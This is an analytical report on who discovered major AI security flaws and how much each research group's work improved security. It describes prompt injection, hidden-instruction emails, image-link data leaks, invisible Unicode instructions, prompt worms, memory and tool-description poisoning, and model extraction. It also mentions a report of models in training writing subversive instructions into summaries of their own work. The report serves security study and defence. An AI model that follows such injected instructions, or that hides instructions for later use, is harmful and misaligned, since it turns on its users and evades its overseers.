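# The security impact of commercial AI security research, compared with academic and independent research

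## Who looks for flaws in AI systems, and what counts as impact

AI security research is the search for ways an attacker could turn an AI system against its users or owner, for instance by making it leak private data or run hostile code. The field grew quickly after 2022, when companies began to connect large language models (the text-producing programs behind products such as ChatGPT) to email, documents, web browsers and programming tools. Some of the research comes from companies that sell protection against the kinds of flaws they publish. University groups, independent researchers and model developers also publish flaws. It is hard to measure how much each group has improved security, because published reports are the easiest thing to count, and publishing a report does not necessarily make anyone safer.

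### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Much of this work concerns prompt injection, in which a language model receives text as data but follows it as an instruction. Rehberger (2024) explains in *Trust No AI* that an application joins its own instructions, the user's request and any outside material into one prompt, so trusted and untrusted text arrive together. The model processes that prompt as a single sequence, and there is no reliable way to give one part priority over another, according to a talk covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026). The injection is "indirect" when it arrives through content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email.

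To steal data through an AI system, an attacker needs a way to get commands to the model and a way to get the data out. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* describes an email with a command in white type on a white background, which the victim cannot see but ChatGPT reads when the victim asks about the inbox. A common way to get the data out is an image link. The injected command instructs the model to write a link to an image on the attacker's server, with private data appended to the address. When the application automatically fetches the image, the server logs the data. Rehberger lists eleven products in which he found and reported this leak, including Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude and Google Bard.

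He also contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which hostile input becomes a database command. Developers have precise guidance for preventing SQL injection but nothing equivalent for prompt injection. A company can therefore fix one reported attack without achieving a class-level fix, which would also stop its variants.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its developer trained it to refuse. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) mentions two typical methods: a made-up scenario in which the chatbot has no restrictions, and a pretend "developer mode". In a jailbreak the person typing is usually the attacker, whereas in indirect prompt injection that person is the victim. Older papers blur the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection". Greshake and colleagues, for example, also use "prompt injection" for getting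 round content restrictions.

### The groups, their money and their access

A security vendor sells security products or services and publishes flaws in other firms' AI systems. Some of these companies specialize in AI. HiddenLayer and Protect AI sell protection for machine-learning models, and Zenity sells it for AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act. Others, such as Trend Micro and the cloud security company Wiz, are general security firms that have added AI to their existing work.

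Customers and investors pay for this research, and the firms are fairly open about what they get in return. Snyk, which sells tools for securing software code, calls its research "a cornerstone of our value" and speaks of "thought leadership". Publishing a flaw helps advertise the firm, which probably tilts its choice of what to look for towards problems that its own product addresses. The flaws can still be real, and outsiders can often repeat a demonstrated attack. A firm's owners can also have an interest in what it publishes. HiddenLayer names Microsoft's venture fund and IBM Ventures among its investors, and Microsoft and IBM both make AI products that a firm like HiddenLayer might examine. These ties are worth knowing about, but they are not evidence that HiddenLayer has suppressed a finding.

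Security vendors can test any product a customer can buy and any open-source code they can download, and clients may let vendors inspect the clients' installations. Vendors normally cannot inspect the internal systems of the product maker, meaning the company or project whose AI system has the flaw and that must fix it.

Academic researchers are paid through salaries and grants, and they are rewarded for publishing papers. They can also test live products from the outside, but they have reason to build experiments that others can rerun. Greshake and colleagues did both, attacking Microsoft's Bing Chat and a set of synthetic applications they had built on GPT-4.

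Independent researchers mostly spend their own time, and sometimes their own money. Rehberger paid $500 for 30 days of access to Devin, Cognition's coding agent, so that he could test it (*I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, on his blog Embrace The Red). Expensive enterprise products are harder to get access to on such a budget.

The model developers' own teams are a separate group, because they work for product makers. For example, a June 2026 conference programme from Stanford (2026) lists Nicholas Carlini and Jerry Wei under Anthropic's name, Wei with a talk on defences against jailbreaks. Such teams can examine models before release and change the product themselves. Willison notes on his page *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* that OpenAI reported that some of its models in training had written subversive instructions into summaries of their own earlier work. No outsider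 could have tested those models at that stage. Counting such work together with outside research would credit outsiders with work that companies did on their own systems.

### Rehberger and Willison

Two independent researchers come up constantly in this field, and they do different jobs.

Johann Rehberger publishes the flaws he finds in AI systems under his own name, although he also has an employer. The *Speaker Profile* published by the CCC, a German hackers' association, lists him as Red Team Director at the games company Electronic Arts. (A red team attacks its own organisation's systems to test them.) He earlier set up red teams at Microsoft and Uber. The byline of *Trust No AI* gives his blog, Embrace The Red, where an employer would normally appear. In *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), on the same blog, he writes that the project took many weekends and evenings. He found flaws in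 every coding agent he reviewed and reported them all. Some product makers fixed theirs within days, others ignored him for months, and a few stopped answering.

Simon Willison mainly names and explains flaws and collects other people's findings. In *About me*, he describes himself as an independent open-source developer who coined "prompt injection" and "the lethal trifecta". The trifecta is the combination, in one AI agent, of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out. Rehberger published a report a day in August 2025, and *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarises the first fifteen in about a line each and describes what they have in common. Rehberger has also coined a term, the "AI Kill Chain", after Willison's trifecta.

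Willison's income is more varied than Rehberger's, and he publishes the details. Sponsors buy a weekly banner on his blog, he works one day a week for the applied research lab Prime Radiant, and he does some consulting and training. He says that the only payment he has taken from a developer of language models was from OpenAI, for his time at a GPT-5 preview. He also receives free credits and early access, often under confidentiality agreements, and Microsoft once covered his flight and hotel for a preview event, which he disclosed in his post about it. Willison (2025) says he makes these disclosures because he regards his credibility as one of his most valuable assets. "Independent" therefore means that a person publishes in their own name, not that they have no interests. The most important difference from a security vendor here is that neither man sells a product that blocks the attacks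 he writes about.

### Whose finding is it?

Each finding is credited to the affiliation that its authors stated on the date they reported it, even if they later changed jobs. A team with more than one kind of affiliation counts as mixed. The date matters because researchers can move between groups. For example, Black Hat, the security conference, introduces Jon (Bitquark) as a former freelance consultant who spent over eight years on Tesla's red team and then became independent.

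The 2023 paper that introduced indirect prompt injection shows that the rule can be messy to apply. Of its six authors, Sahar Abdelnabi, Thorsten Holz and Mario Fritz listed the CISPA Helmholtz Center, a German public research institute, as their affiliation, and Shailesh Mishra listed Saarland University. Christoph Endres listed only a company, sequire technology, while Kai Greshake, the first author, listed both the university and the company. People often call it an academic paper, which is fair because five of the six had a university or public institute affiliation, but the company could also claim the first author. Under the rule, the paper is mixed and counts toward neither the academic nor the commercial total.

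Invariant Labs is harder to classify, because the same people changed category while doing much the same work. The company became an official spin-off of the university ETH Zurich in August 2024, and its announcement, *ETH Spin-Off* (2024), says that it builds on the founders' earlier research there. It sold tools for monitoring AI agents and enforcing rules on them (SiliconANGLE, *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities*, 2025). Snyk bought the company in June 2025. The role of two ETH professors, Martin Vechev and Florian Tramèr, is unclear. Snyk (2025) names them among the people who led the company, while Invariant Labs' team page calls them advisors and gives their posts at ETH. Co-founder Beurer-Kellner's publication list includes AgentDojo, a 2024 test environment for prompt injection that he, his co-founder Marc Fischer and Tramèr wrote with three others.

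The rule counts what Invariant published under its own name as security vendor research, including its work on "tool poisoning", an attack that Snyk credits it with discovering and naming. This is defensible because the company chose the topic and sold a scanner for it. But much of the skill came from a public university, and a tally by affiliation records only where people worked when they published. The tally is therefore only a proxy for what the commercial market added.

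Labels in the press and in conference programmes cause smaller problems. Infosecurity Magazine's headline calls the speaker Ariel Fogel an "OWASP researcher", after the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. The article says he works at the security vendor Pillar Security, and this report classifies him by that job. Synack (2026), a company that sells security testing, announced that a member of its red team would speak at Black Hat as an independent researcher for a separate company. This report classifies the speaker by that stated affiliation, even though Synack put out the press release.

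### From private report to public record

Most of the findings above went through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and gives the product maker time to fix it before publishing. Willison mentions periods of 90 and 120 days in Rehberger's case, after which Rehberger published whether or not a fix existed.

When one flaw affects several products, the parties may agree on an embargo, a date before which nobody publishes. The reason, according to jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026), is that if one maker releases its fix early, attackers can study it and work out that another product still has the flaw. An embargo also assumes that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime, and that assumption has weakened. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Tarreau, 2026) contributed to a mailing-list debate in which one participant was tempted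 to presume that others could trivially discover any flaw found through research with a language model, and to drop embargoes for such flaws.

Some disclosed flaws then get a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities with one identifier per flaw. Only organisations called numbering authorities may assign the identifiers. The authority may be the product's maker or a security firm, and it may not have found the flaw itself, so counts of records by authority differ from counts by finder. The records also vary in detail. The US standards institute NIST used to add metadata to nearly all of them, but its backlog grew from about 2,100 records to almost 30,000 during 2024, and it has since stopped trying to add metadata to most records, according to Risky Bulletin's *NIST gives up enriching most CVEs*.

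### Output, outcome and counterfactual effect

Output is what researchers publish. Fifteen reports in fifteen days is a lot of output.

An outcome is a change that follows from a report. In February 2024 Microsoft received a report of a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email steer the assistant into preparing private data for theft, and it fixed the flaw that July. Research output often leads to no such change. Rehberger reported a weakness in the AI features of Google Docs in June 2023 and described it as unresolved in his paper of December 2024. An outcome can also be partial. The security firm Oasis reported three linked flaws in Claude, and TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* said that one was fixed and that work on the other two was under way. Sometimes the only public evidence of an outcome is the finder's word. Radware, the security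 vendor that found ZombieAgent, says OpenAI fixed it but gives no details of how.

Counterfactual effect is the part of the outcome that would not have happened otherwise, or not so soon. It is the impact that matters most for this comparison, but no record contains it. When Rehberger tried to trap ChatGPT in an endless loop of tool calls, he found that OpenAI had already thought of the threat and capped the loop at ten, so his test did not cause that protection. He also reported a flaw in Anthropic's file-access software that another researcher, Elad Beber, reported independently, so Anthropic would still have heard about it if either of them had stayed silent.

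The six kinds of evidence available get different distances along this path:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dated first reports | Output, and who was first in public | Whether anyone acted; who knew earlier in private |
| Fix records | Outcome, if the product maker confirms the change | Whether variants still work; whether a fix was coming anyway |
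| CVE records | Output that a numbering authority accepted; outcome, if the record names a fixed version | Flaws that never received an identifier |
| Attack records | That a flaw mattered outside the laboratory | Whether the report helped defenders or attackers more |
| Framework entries | Outcome in a shared reference work | Whether any product changed |
| Citations | Influence on other researchers | Whether any product changed |

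Research can be cited even when the vendor has not confirmed a fix. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) cites many of Rehberger's posts, including one on Devin, but when he published his Devin findings, Cognition had not answered his questions about a fix for more than 120 days. Framework entries are a weak measure for a different reason, because the people who supply findings also help write the frameworks. HiddenLayer joined a project to expand MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and Rehberger has also contributed to it. Work like Willison's, which gives a problem a useful name rather than reporting a specific bug, hardly appears in fix or CVE records, so those two measures will understate his impact.

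Rediscovery comes closest to measuring counterfactual effect. If two parties find the same flaw separately, the time between their reports roughly indicates how much sooner the first one made a fix possible. That gap is probably shrinking. Valsorda (2026) argues that language models are now as good as almost any security researcher and that anyone can run them, so the scarce work is now deciding which of the many suspected flaws are real. He may overstate this, and publication can still push a slow vendor to fix a flaw sooner. But if he is even roughly right, describing a class of flaws in 2022 or 2023 is much more likely to have had a counterfactual effect than reporting one more bug of that class in 2026.

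## Dated reports: who first found attacks delivered as instructions

The first report of a flaw class, a kind of weakness that recurs across products, is the earliest public description that outsiders can date. The description has to be specific enough for a reader to recognise the weakness in another product, but it need not include a working attack. Private reports, even well-documented ones, belong on a separate list because only the two parties could act on them. This rule favours people who publish quickly, and its results are provisional because someone may find earlier work.

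### Prompt injection in 2022

Researchers knew before 2022 that added text could control a language model's output. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) links to earlier work on "universal adversarial triggers", strings that push a model towards a chosen output when attached to any input. Those strings could be gibberish, whereas prompt injection uses instructions in plain English.

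Jeremy McHugh, chief executive of the AI security vendor Preamble, argues in the company's *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class* (2026) that these attacks only became possible once developers trained models to obey. OpenAI released InstructGPT, its first widely used models of that kind, in January 2022. His timing is roughly right, but his claim is a bit too strong. Selvi showed in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022) that an attacker can also hijack a model that merely imitates the examples in its prompt, by supplying different ones.

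Preamble says it found the flaw in early May 2022 while testing GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. In one test it gave the model a list of sentences to mark true or false, then added a line telling it to ignore its earlier instructions and mark one of the sentences false. GPT-3 marked it false. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May, sent more examples the next day, and followed up on 19 May with ways to reduce the risk. It says OpenAI acknowledged the first email within 30 minutes. Preamble published none of this until 22 September.

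By then the flaw was public. The earliest dated description is in *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*, which Branch, Cefalu and colleagues submitted on 5 September 2022. They wrote 40 prompts that asked a model to classify something, and added an instruction to ignore the request and give a wrong label. In their GPT-3 example, the wrong label beat the right one by nearly 14 percentage points. They also report that the injection succeeded 42.5% of the time on BERT and 67.5% on RoBERTa and ALBERT, three older models. Those three results are weaker evidence than they look, because such models fill in blanks and aren't trained to follow instructions. They may have chosen the injected label simply because it appeared in the text.

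Six days later, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in his own name. He had asked GPT-3 to translate a passage into French, and the model followed an order inside the passage instead. Warning the model in the prompt that the passage might contain tricks did not help. Willison named the attack on 12 September and explained that it mattered because developers were building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed. He also published his own attack, which made the model print the developer's hidden prompt. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) tested this "prompt leaking" systematically in November. Some later papers, such as *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen, 2025), cite it for the basic observation.

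Under the publication rule, Branch and colleagues were first by six days. Their team counts as mixed because Branch listed Tufts University as an affiliation and the other seven authors listed Preamble, which also funded the work. The contribution statement credits Branch with the experiments and the draft, and the Preamble staff with the idea. Preamble therefore has a good claim to the first public report as well as the first private one.

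The paper by Branch and colleagues is a rather thin first report, though. They call the flaw a major security vulnerability, but they treat it mostly as a weakness in text classification and say little about how applications mix a developer's instructions with a stranger's text. A developer who read the paper could easily have missed that the flaw applied to a translation service. Willison found the paper through a Hacker News user called upwardbound, whose profile lists them as a researcher at Preamble. Willison described it as an academic paper, although seven of its eight authors worked for a company.

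### What Preamble's emails prove

The claim that Preamble privately found the attack first rests mainly on pictures of emails on its own website. If the emails are genuine, Preamble told OpenAI how to override GPT-3's instructions in classification tasks four months before Goodside's tweets. Even so, someone else may have found the attack earlier and also kept quiet. Some of the apparent corroboration is circular. Selvi, who wrote for the security firm NCC Group, states as fact that Jon Cefalu of Preamble reported the flaw first, but he cites Preamble's page, which in turn recommends his article as the definitive guide.

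The Branch paper is better support. In it, Branch and colleagues mention that they reported the vulnerability to OpenAI, and they wrote this before Goodside's tweets, when there was no fame to gain from the claim. They don't date the report, but Preamble (2024) also says that it filed a provisional patent application in May 2022, and a patent filing date is much harder to fake than a picture of an email. Preamble's claim is probably true. It is less clear who at Preamble deserves the credit, since Cefalu writes that he personally found the flaw and McHugh speaks of a team.

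Cefalu went public in a comment under Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022), and gave the month's news coverage and attacks in the wild as his reasons for "declassifying" the report. By then Preamble also had a commercial reason. The company now holds a patent on its method of mitigating prompt injection by separating trusted instructions from untrusted text, and says the patent gives it exclusive rights to use or license that method. McHugh writes that Preamble has worked on the problem "longer than anyone in the world", and the company's website index lists the disclosure timeline as Preamble's "context for early discovery claims". None of this makes the discovery claim false, but if the patent is as broad as the press release suggests, it could make a useful defence more expensive for everyone else.

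The private report seems to have protected no one. Preamble concedes in *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* (2025) that the flaw in GPT-3 had no quick fix and was still there months later when others found it. By September 2022 OpenAI offered a model that took the instruction and the input separately, but Willison noted that instructions in the input still worked. Meanwhile, developers who had not been warned kept connecting GPT-3 to their products.

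Publication quickly got more people working on defences. Within a day of his first tweets, Goodside proposed putting the untrusted text in quotation marks in a fixed format, and Brian Mastenbrook broke that defence. By December, Selvi could list partial measures such as limiting input length and checking that the output has the expected form. Publication did not reach everyone. On 15 September, three days after Willison's post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer tweets about remote work. Strangers soon got it to threaten the president. The AI Incident Database's *Report 2076* links the Branch paper to that incident.

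Preamble reported the flaw privately, which makes most sense when a fix is on the way. Here the main defence was for developers to avoid giving the model dangerous jobs, which they could only do if they knew about the flaw. Secrecy may have spared a few companies some embarrassment, though, and McHugh himself calls the impact in 2022 minimal, because the models could not reach the internet or anyone's files.

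### Instructions from someone other than the user

Indirect prompt injection has a clearer history, which Koltermann (2023) recounts in *Security vulnerabilities in AI chatbots uncovered through successful cooperation between CISPA researchers*. In mid-February 2023, Kai Greshake and Christoph Endres of sequire technology brought their idea for the attack to CISPA. Researchers there ran the first successful experiments, and the group wrote up its initial findings within a week. The group later confirmed the attacks on Bing Chat.

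Although the paper counts as mixed, the idea came from sequire, a security vendor whose services include advice on using AI safely. Calling it an academic discovery leaves out the contribution of a vendor's employee. Endres credits CISPA with evaluating, confirming and developing the result, so the academics also contributed substantially.

The February 2023 date holds up, though two earlier cases come close. The recruitment bot of 2022 read tweets from strangers, so instructions were already arriving through content. Selvi's December article includes the example of a forum post with instructions for an automated hate-speech detector to clear it. Neither case had a victim who was using the assistant for their own purposes, with their own data at stake. Greshake and colleagues described how to attack such a person remotely and worked out what an attacker could do next, from stealing data to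 spreading a worm. In *Compromising LLMs*, Willison called their work the most thorough review of prompt injection he had seen.

Greshake's team also told product makers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, who could not fully fix the problem either, but unlike Preamble, the team published within weeks. Koltermann credits its report with helping to prompt a position paper from the BSI, Germany's federal information security office. In July the BSI advised companies to assess the risk of indirect prompt injection specifically and to require human approval before an AI system takes a critical action. The team's timing was lucky, because Microsoft had just connected a chatbot to web search, but publishing the warning also gave other organisations something to act on.

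### Getting data out and hiding the instructions

Roman Samoilenko described the image-link leak under his own name in the spring of 2023. In his version, the victim copied text from a malicious web page and pasted it into ChatGPT without noticing the instructions that came with it. ChatGPT then displayed an image whose address contained data from the chat. Marketers have long used the same underlying trick, putting tiny images in emails to learn when someone opens them. Samoilenko's contribution was to see that a language model could be made to write the image's address.

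Rehberger found the same leak in one product after another. Willison, in *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*, describes Rehberger's attack on NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about documents, which used instructions placed in a source document. According to Willison, OpenAI took its first steps against the ChatGPT leak only in December 2023. In 2025, the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot still ended with an automatic image request.

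In May 2023, Rehberger attacked ChatGPT through its plugins, add-ons that let it browse the web or use other services. One plugin fetched a web page with hidden instructions. ChatGPT then used another plugin to read the user's latest email, put a summary of it in a web address, and opened that address. Willison called this the first working demonstration he had seen of a prompt injection stealing private data through ChatGPT plugins. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, Rehberger points out that the attacker doesn't need to own the page, only to control some of its text. On many sites, people who leave comments could do this.

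Goodside reported invisible instructions in January 2024, again on his own account. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every written character, includes a set of "tag" characters that mirror ordinary letters but are invisible on most screens. A model can still read them, so a person can paste what looks like harmless text into a chatbot and unknowingly deliver hidden instructions. Rehberger soon used the same trick to hide stolen data in a model's output.

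Academics had published part of the technique in 2021, when *Bad Characters*, by Nicholas Boucher and colleagues, showed that invisible characters could make language systems misread text. Those characters corrupted the input, whereas Goodside's spelled out instructions, so his report is still the first of this attack. But anyone who had read the 2021 paper and knew about prompt injection already knew most of what the attack required.

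### Worms and memory

A self-spreading prompt instructs a model to copy the prompt into whatever it sends out. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated one in March 2024 against email assistants in a test setup. According to Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* (2024), the attacker's email first entered the assistant's database. When the assistant retrieved the email to answer a later question, it passed the text to GPT-4 or Google's Gemini Pro, which followed the instructions and took private data from other emails. The reply carried the prompt to the next recipient, whose assistant stored it. Cohen and Nassi worked at universities and Bitton at the software company Intuit, so this team also combined academic and commercial researchers.

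They were the first to demonstrate that, but they did not discover this class of attack. Greshake's group had already listed worms among the threats in 2023, and the slides for its Black Hat talk that summer, *Compromising LLMs* (2023), include a heading on infecting other language models.

The slides also cover infecting a model's memory. Some assistants keep notes about a user and load them into later conversations, so an instruction that gets into the notes comes back every time. In May 2024 Rehberger showed that a document or web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT, and that September he used the memory to keep sending the user's later conversations to an attacker. The general idea was already public, but he proved that it worked in a product with millions of users, which is harder for a product maker to dismiss than a slide. He could not have done this much earlier, because OpenAI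 only began testing the memory feature in February 2024.

### Rule files and tool descriptions

Security vendors have their clearest first reports in 2025, after companies started selling agents that write code and use other software.

AI coding assistants automatically load coding-rule files, which describe a project's conventions, such as which libraries to use. In March 2025 Pillar Security showed that an attacker could put instructions in such a file and make the assistant add malicious code to a program. The attacker could write the instructions in invisible characters so that a human reviewer would see nothing odd. Developers also copy these files between projects, so a poisoned one can spread. The techniques were already public. Greshake's team had attacked code-completion tools in 2023, and Goodside had shown the invisible-character trick. Pillar's contribution was noticing that people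 rarely inspected these files, even though assistants followed them.

In April 2025, Invariant Labs reported poisoned tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Each MCP tool comes with a text description that explains its purpose to the model. An attacker who offers a tool can hide instructions in that description, and the model reads them even if it never uses the tool. Invariant Labs also noted that a tool's owner could change the description after the user had approved it.

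In 2023 Umar Iqbal, Tadayoshi Kohno and Franziska Roesner, all at universities, published *LLM Platform Security*, a study of ChatGPT plugins. They had noticed that a plugin's description could contain instructions that affected the rest of the conversation, which is recognisably the same weakness. Invariant Labs can fairly claim the name and the first demonstration for MCP, but the broader claim to have discovered the idea looks doubtful. The consequences were worse for MCP because the connected agents could often read files on the user's computer.

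### New classes or new channels?

These later finds might be new classes of flaw, or they might all be indirect prompt injection through a different channel. The comparison between commercial, academic and independent research changes considerably depending on which is true.

| Attack | Earliest public description | Finder's group | Rival or later work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompt injection | Branch and colleagues, September 2022 | Mixed: AI security vendor and university | Preamble's private report, May 2022 |
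| Indirect prompt injection | Greshake and colleagues, February 2023 | Mixed: security vendor, university and public institute | Hijacked Twitter bot, September 2022 |
| Image-link leak | Samoilenko, spring 2023 | Independent | Rehberger's reports on many products |
| Invisible instructions | Goodside, January 2024 | Independent | Academic work on invisible characters, 2021 |
| Self-spreading prompts | Greshake and colleagues, 2023 | Mixed | Cohen, Bitton and Nassi's email worm, 2024 |
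| Instructions in memory | Greshake and colleagues, 2023 | Mixed | Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT, 2024 |
| Poisoned rule files | Pillar Security, March 2025 | AI security vendor | Attacks on code completion, 2023 |
| Poisoned tool descriptions | Invariant Labs, April 2025, for MCP | AI security vendor | Academic study of plugins, 2023 |

These attacks can be seen as "new channels" for prompt injection because they share a cause. A poisoned tool description and a poisoned email both work because the model does not separate data from instructions, a problem also described in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Those who find the attacks sometimes accept this view. Tenable, a security vendor, found that a link could make ChatGPT run a prompt as soon as the page loaded, and its report, *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web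 Interface*, calls this an "attack vector". Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* covers a study of Google's Gemini assistants that likewise presents memory poisoning and tool misuse as results of indirect prompt injection.

On the channel reading, anyone who understood the 2023 paper could also expect each new source of text for a model to become a new way to attack it. Browser agents, which operate a web browser for the user, are an example. In October 2025 the browser company Brave published attacks in which an agent opened the user's Gmail and sent an email title to an outside site. Willison saw the ease of such demonstrations as a reason to distrust browser agents as a whole.

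The argument for calling these attacks "new classes" is that they require different defenses. A company that scans incoming emails and web pages for suspicious instructions will not catch a poisoned tool description, because it treats the description as part of its own configuration. It needs to show users the full description and detect later changes. Defending rule files requires a code-review tool that displays invisible characters, and defending memory requires a way to see and delete what the assistant has stored. Web security similarly distinguishes "stored" from "reflected" cross-site scripting. Both let an attacker run code in a victim's browser for the same underlying reason, but defenders find separate names useful because they look for the two in different places.

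The channel reading is more convincing on who discovered what. Pillar Security and Invariant Labs usefully told defenders where to look, but neither identified a new reason why models fail. Grouping the later finds by cause leaves only direct injection, indirect injection and the leak through images. People at companies still supplied the idea for the first two, working with academics who ran the experiments. Security vendors therefore look weaker on their recent solo discoveries, and stronger on the foundational ones, than a simple count of the table suggests. Academic teams without a company partner have no row in the table, unless the plugin study is credited with tool descriptions instead of Invariant Labs.

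### What discovery dates miss about Willison

Willison has no row in the table either, because he discovered none of these classes of attack. His own prompt-leaking example was a variation on Goodside's attack. He contributed a name, an argument about defences, a design, and a test that customers can apply.

Willison's name for the flaw, "prompt injection", gave people who had seen odd behaviour in separate products a shared term to search for, and it made clear to programmers that this was a security problem. Preamble had earlier called the flaw "command injection", which describes it about as well, but had told almost nobody. Preamble now uses Willison's term in its marketing.

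The name also invited a misleading comparison with SQL injection. Developers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, and Willison first hoped that model developers would offer something similar. In April 2023 he added a note to his original post that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models of the time. The NCSC makes much the same objection to the analogy. The name may have encouraged some developers to wait for a fix like the one for SQL injection.

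Five days after naming the attack, Willison argued that using more AI to detect injections was not good enough. In one of his examples, from Marco Buono, a prompt asks a model whether an injection has taken place, but the attacker's text tells the model to answer no, and it does. Many security vendors sell detectors. These can still stop crude attacks, and Selvi recommended a similar check as one layer among several. But a company whose revenue depends on detection has little reason to publicise the argument that detection will always leave gaps.

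Willison's dual-model design, from April 2023, limits the harm an injection can do if a model follows it. Only a privileged model can use tools, and it never sees untrusted text, which a separate quarantined model reads. Ordinary software passes results between them under labels, so the privileged model can give the instruction "send summary 1 to the user" without reading the summary. In 2025 Google DeepMind extended the idea in a system called CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from. TechSpot reports that if an action such as sending a message involves data from a risky source, CaMeL can block it or ask the user to confirm it. Willison called CaMeL "the first credible mitigation" that does not rely on more AI. He is not a neutral judge, because CaMeL builds on his proposal, but DeepMind's use of that proposal is evidence of influence that a list of discoveries would not show.

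The lethal trifecta, which Simon Willison named in June 2025, is less technical. A customer can check an agent for the three ingredients and remove one, such as the ability to send information out, without knowing about any specific bug. This works against attacks that steal data, including most of Rehberger's, but it doesn't protect against Pillar's poisoned rule files, which put malicious code in the customer's own program, or the wrong labels in Preamble's first tests.

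## Dated reports: who first found attacks on models, data and AI software

The attacks covered so far are instructions written in words. The attacks in this section exploit the arithmetic inside a trained model, the data it learned from, or the ordinary software around it. Several are much older than chatbots. The rule for deciding who was first is the same.

### Fooling a classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and ordinary email. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a classifier puts it in the wrong category. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the idea to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a simple filter and leave it readable. Spammers did much the same by misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones.

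Some researchers then hoped that more complex classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own detector for malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attack worked for only 0.025% of the files. But that attack suited simple classifiers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which Šrndić and Laskov co-wrote, overturned their result with an attack designed for complex classifiers. It was first presented in September 2013. The attacker calculates the gradient of the classifier's score, meaning how much the score would change if each part of the input changed a little, then makes the changes that lower the score fastest and repeats this until the file passes as harmless. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier can train a substitute on similar data and attack that, because the altered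 file will often fool the original too.

That December, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the same weakness in image recognition and coined the name "adversarial examples". They had been trying to understand what these networks learn, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a wrong label of their choice. The changes they found were almost imperceptible, although they had expected visible changes to the object. On handwritten digits, small changes of this kind reduced a network's accuracy to zero, while the network still classified about half the digits correctly when random noise made them hardly readable.

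Biggio's academic group was first by about three months. Szegedy's team had authors from Google, Facebook and universities. Biggio and Roli have a stake in this history and also list an affiliation with a company, Pluribus One, but the publication dates support their account. Two teams with different aims found the same thing in the same year, so the discovery would probably have come almost as soon without either one.

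### Copying models and recovering their data

Model extraction means copying a model by sending it queries and studying the answers. It threatens companies that charge per query, and anyone whose fraud filter depends on attackers not knowing how it works. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, noticed that commercial services returned a confidence value along with each category. For a common type of model called logistic regression, that value gives away the secret. The confidence p depends on the input x through

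p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where the weights w and the constant b are what the owner wants to hide. Rearranging gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b, which is an ordinary linear equation. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are usually enough to solve for all of them.

Tramèr and colleagues, who were all at universities, copied a model on Amazon's service exactly with 650 queries in 70 seconds. A decision tree on BigML, another service, took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. They had trained the target models in their own accounts, and they told the affected services in February 2016. The obvious defence is for a service to return only the predicted category. The attack then took up to 100 times as many queries, but the copies still agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs. To get around this defence, the team extended an algorithm that Lowd and Meek had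 devised for simple classifiers about a decade earlier, so Lowd and Meek have the best rival claim to having found this kind of attack first.

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack that infers whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, learning that a person's record was used would reveal their diagnosis. The attack works because models often respond differently to records they were trained on. The attacker trains several "shadow models" on similar data, knowing which records went into each, and uses their outputs to train another model to recognize this difference. The attacker then applies that model to the target model's outputs. In tests with shoppers' purchase records, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% against Google's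 service and 74% against Amazon's.

Shokri and colleagues, also an academic team, acknowledge that their problem is essentially the older one of working out from published statistics whether a person's data is in a pool. They added a method for an attacker who has no such statistics and can only query a model.

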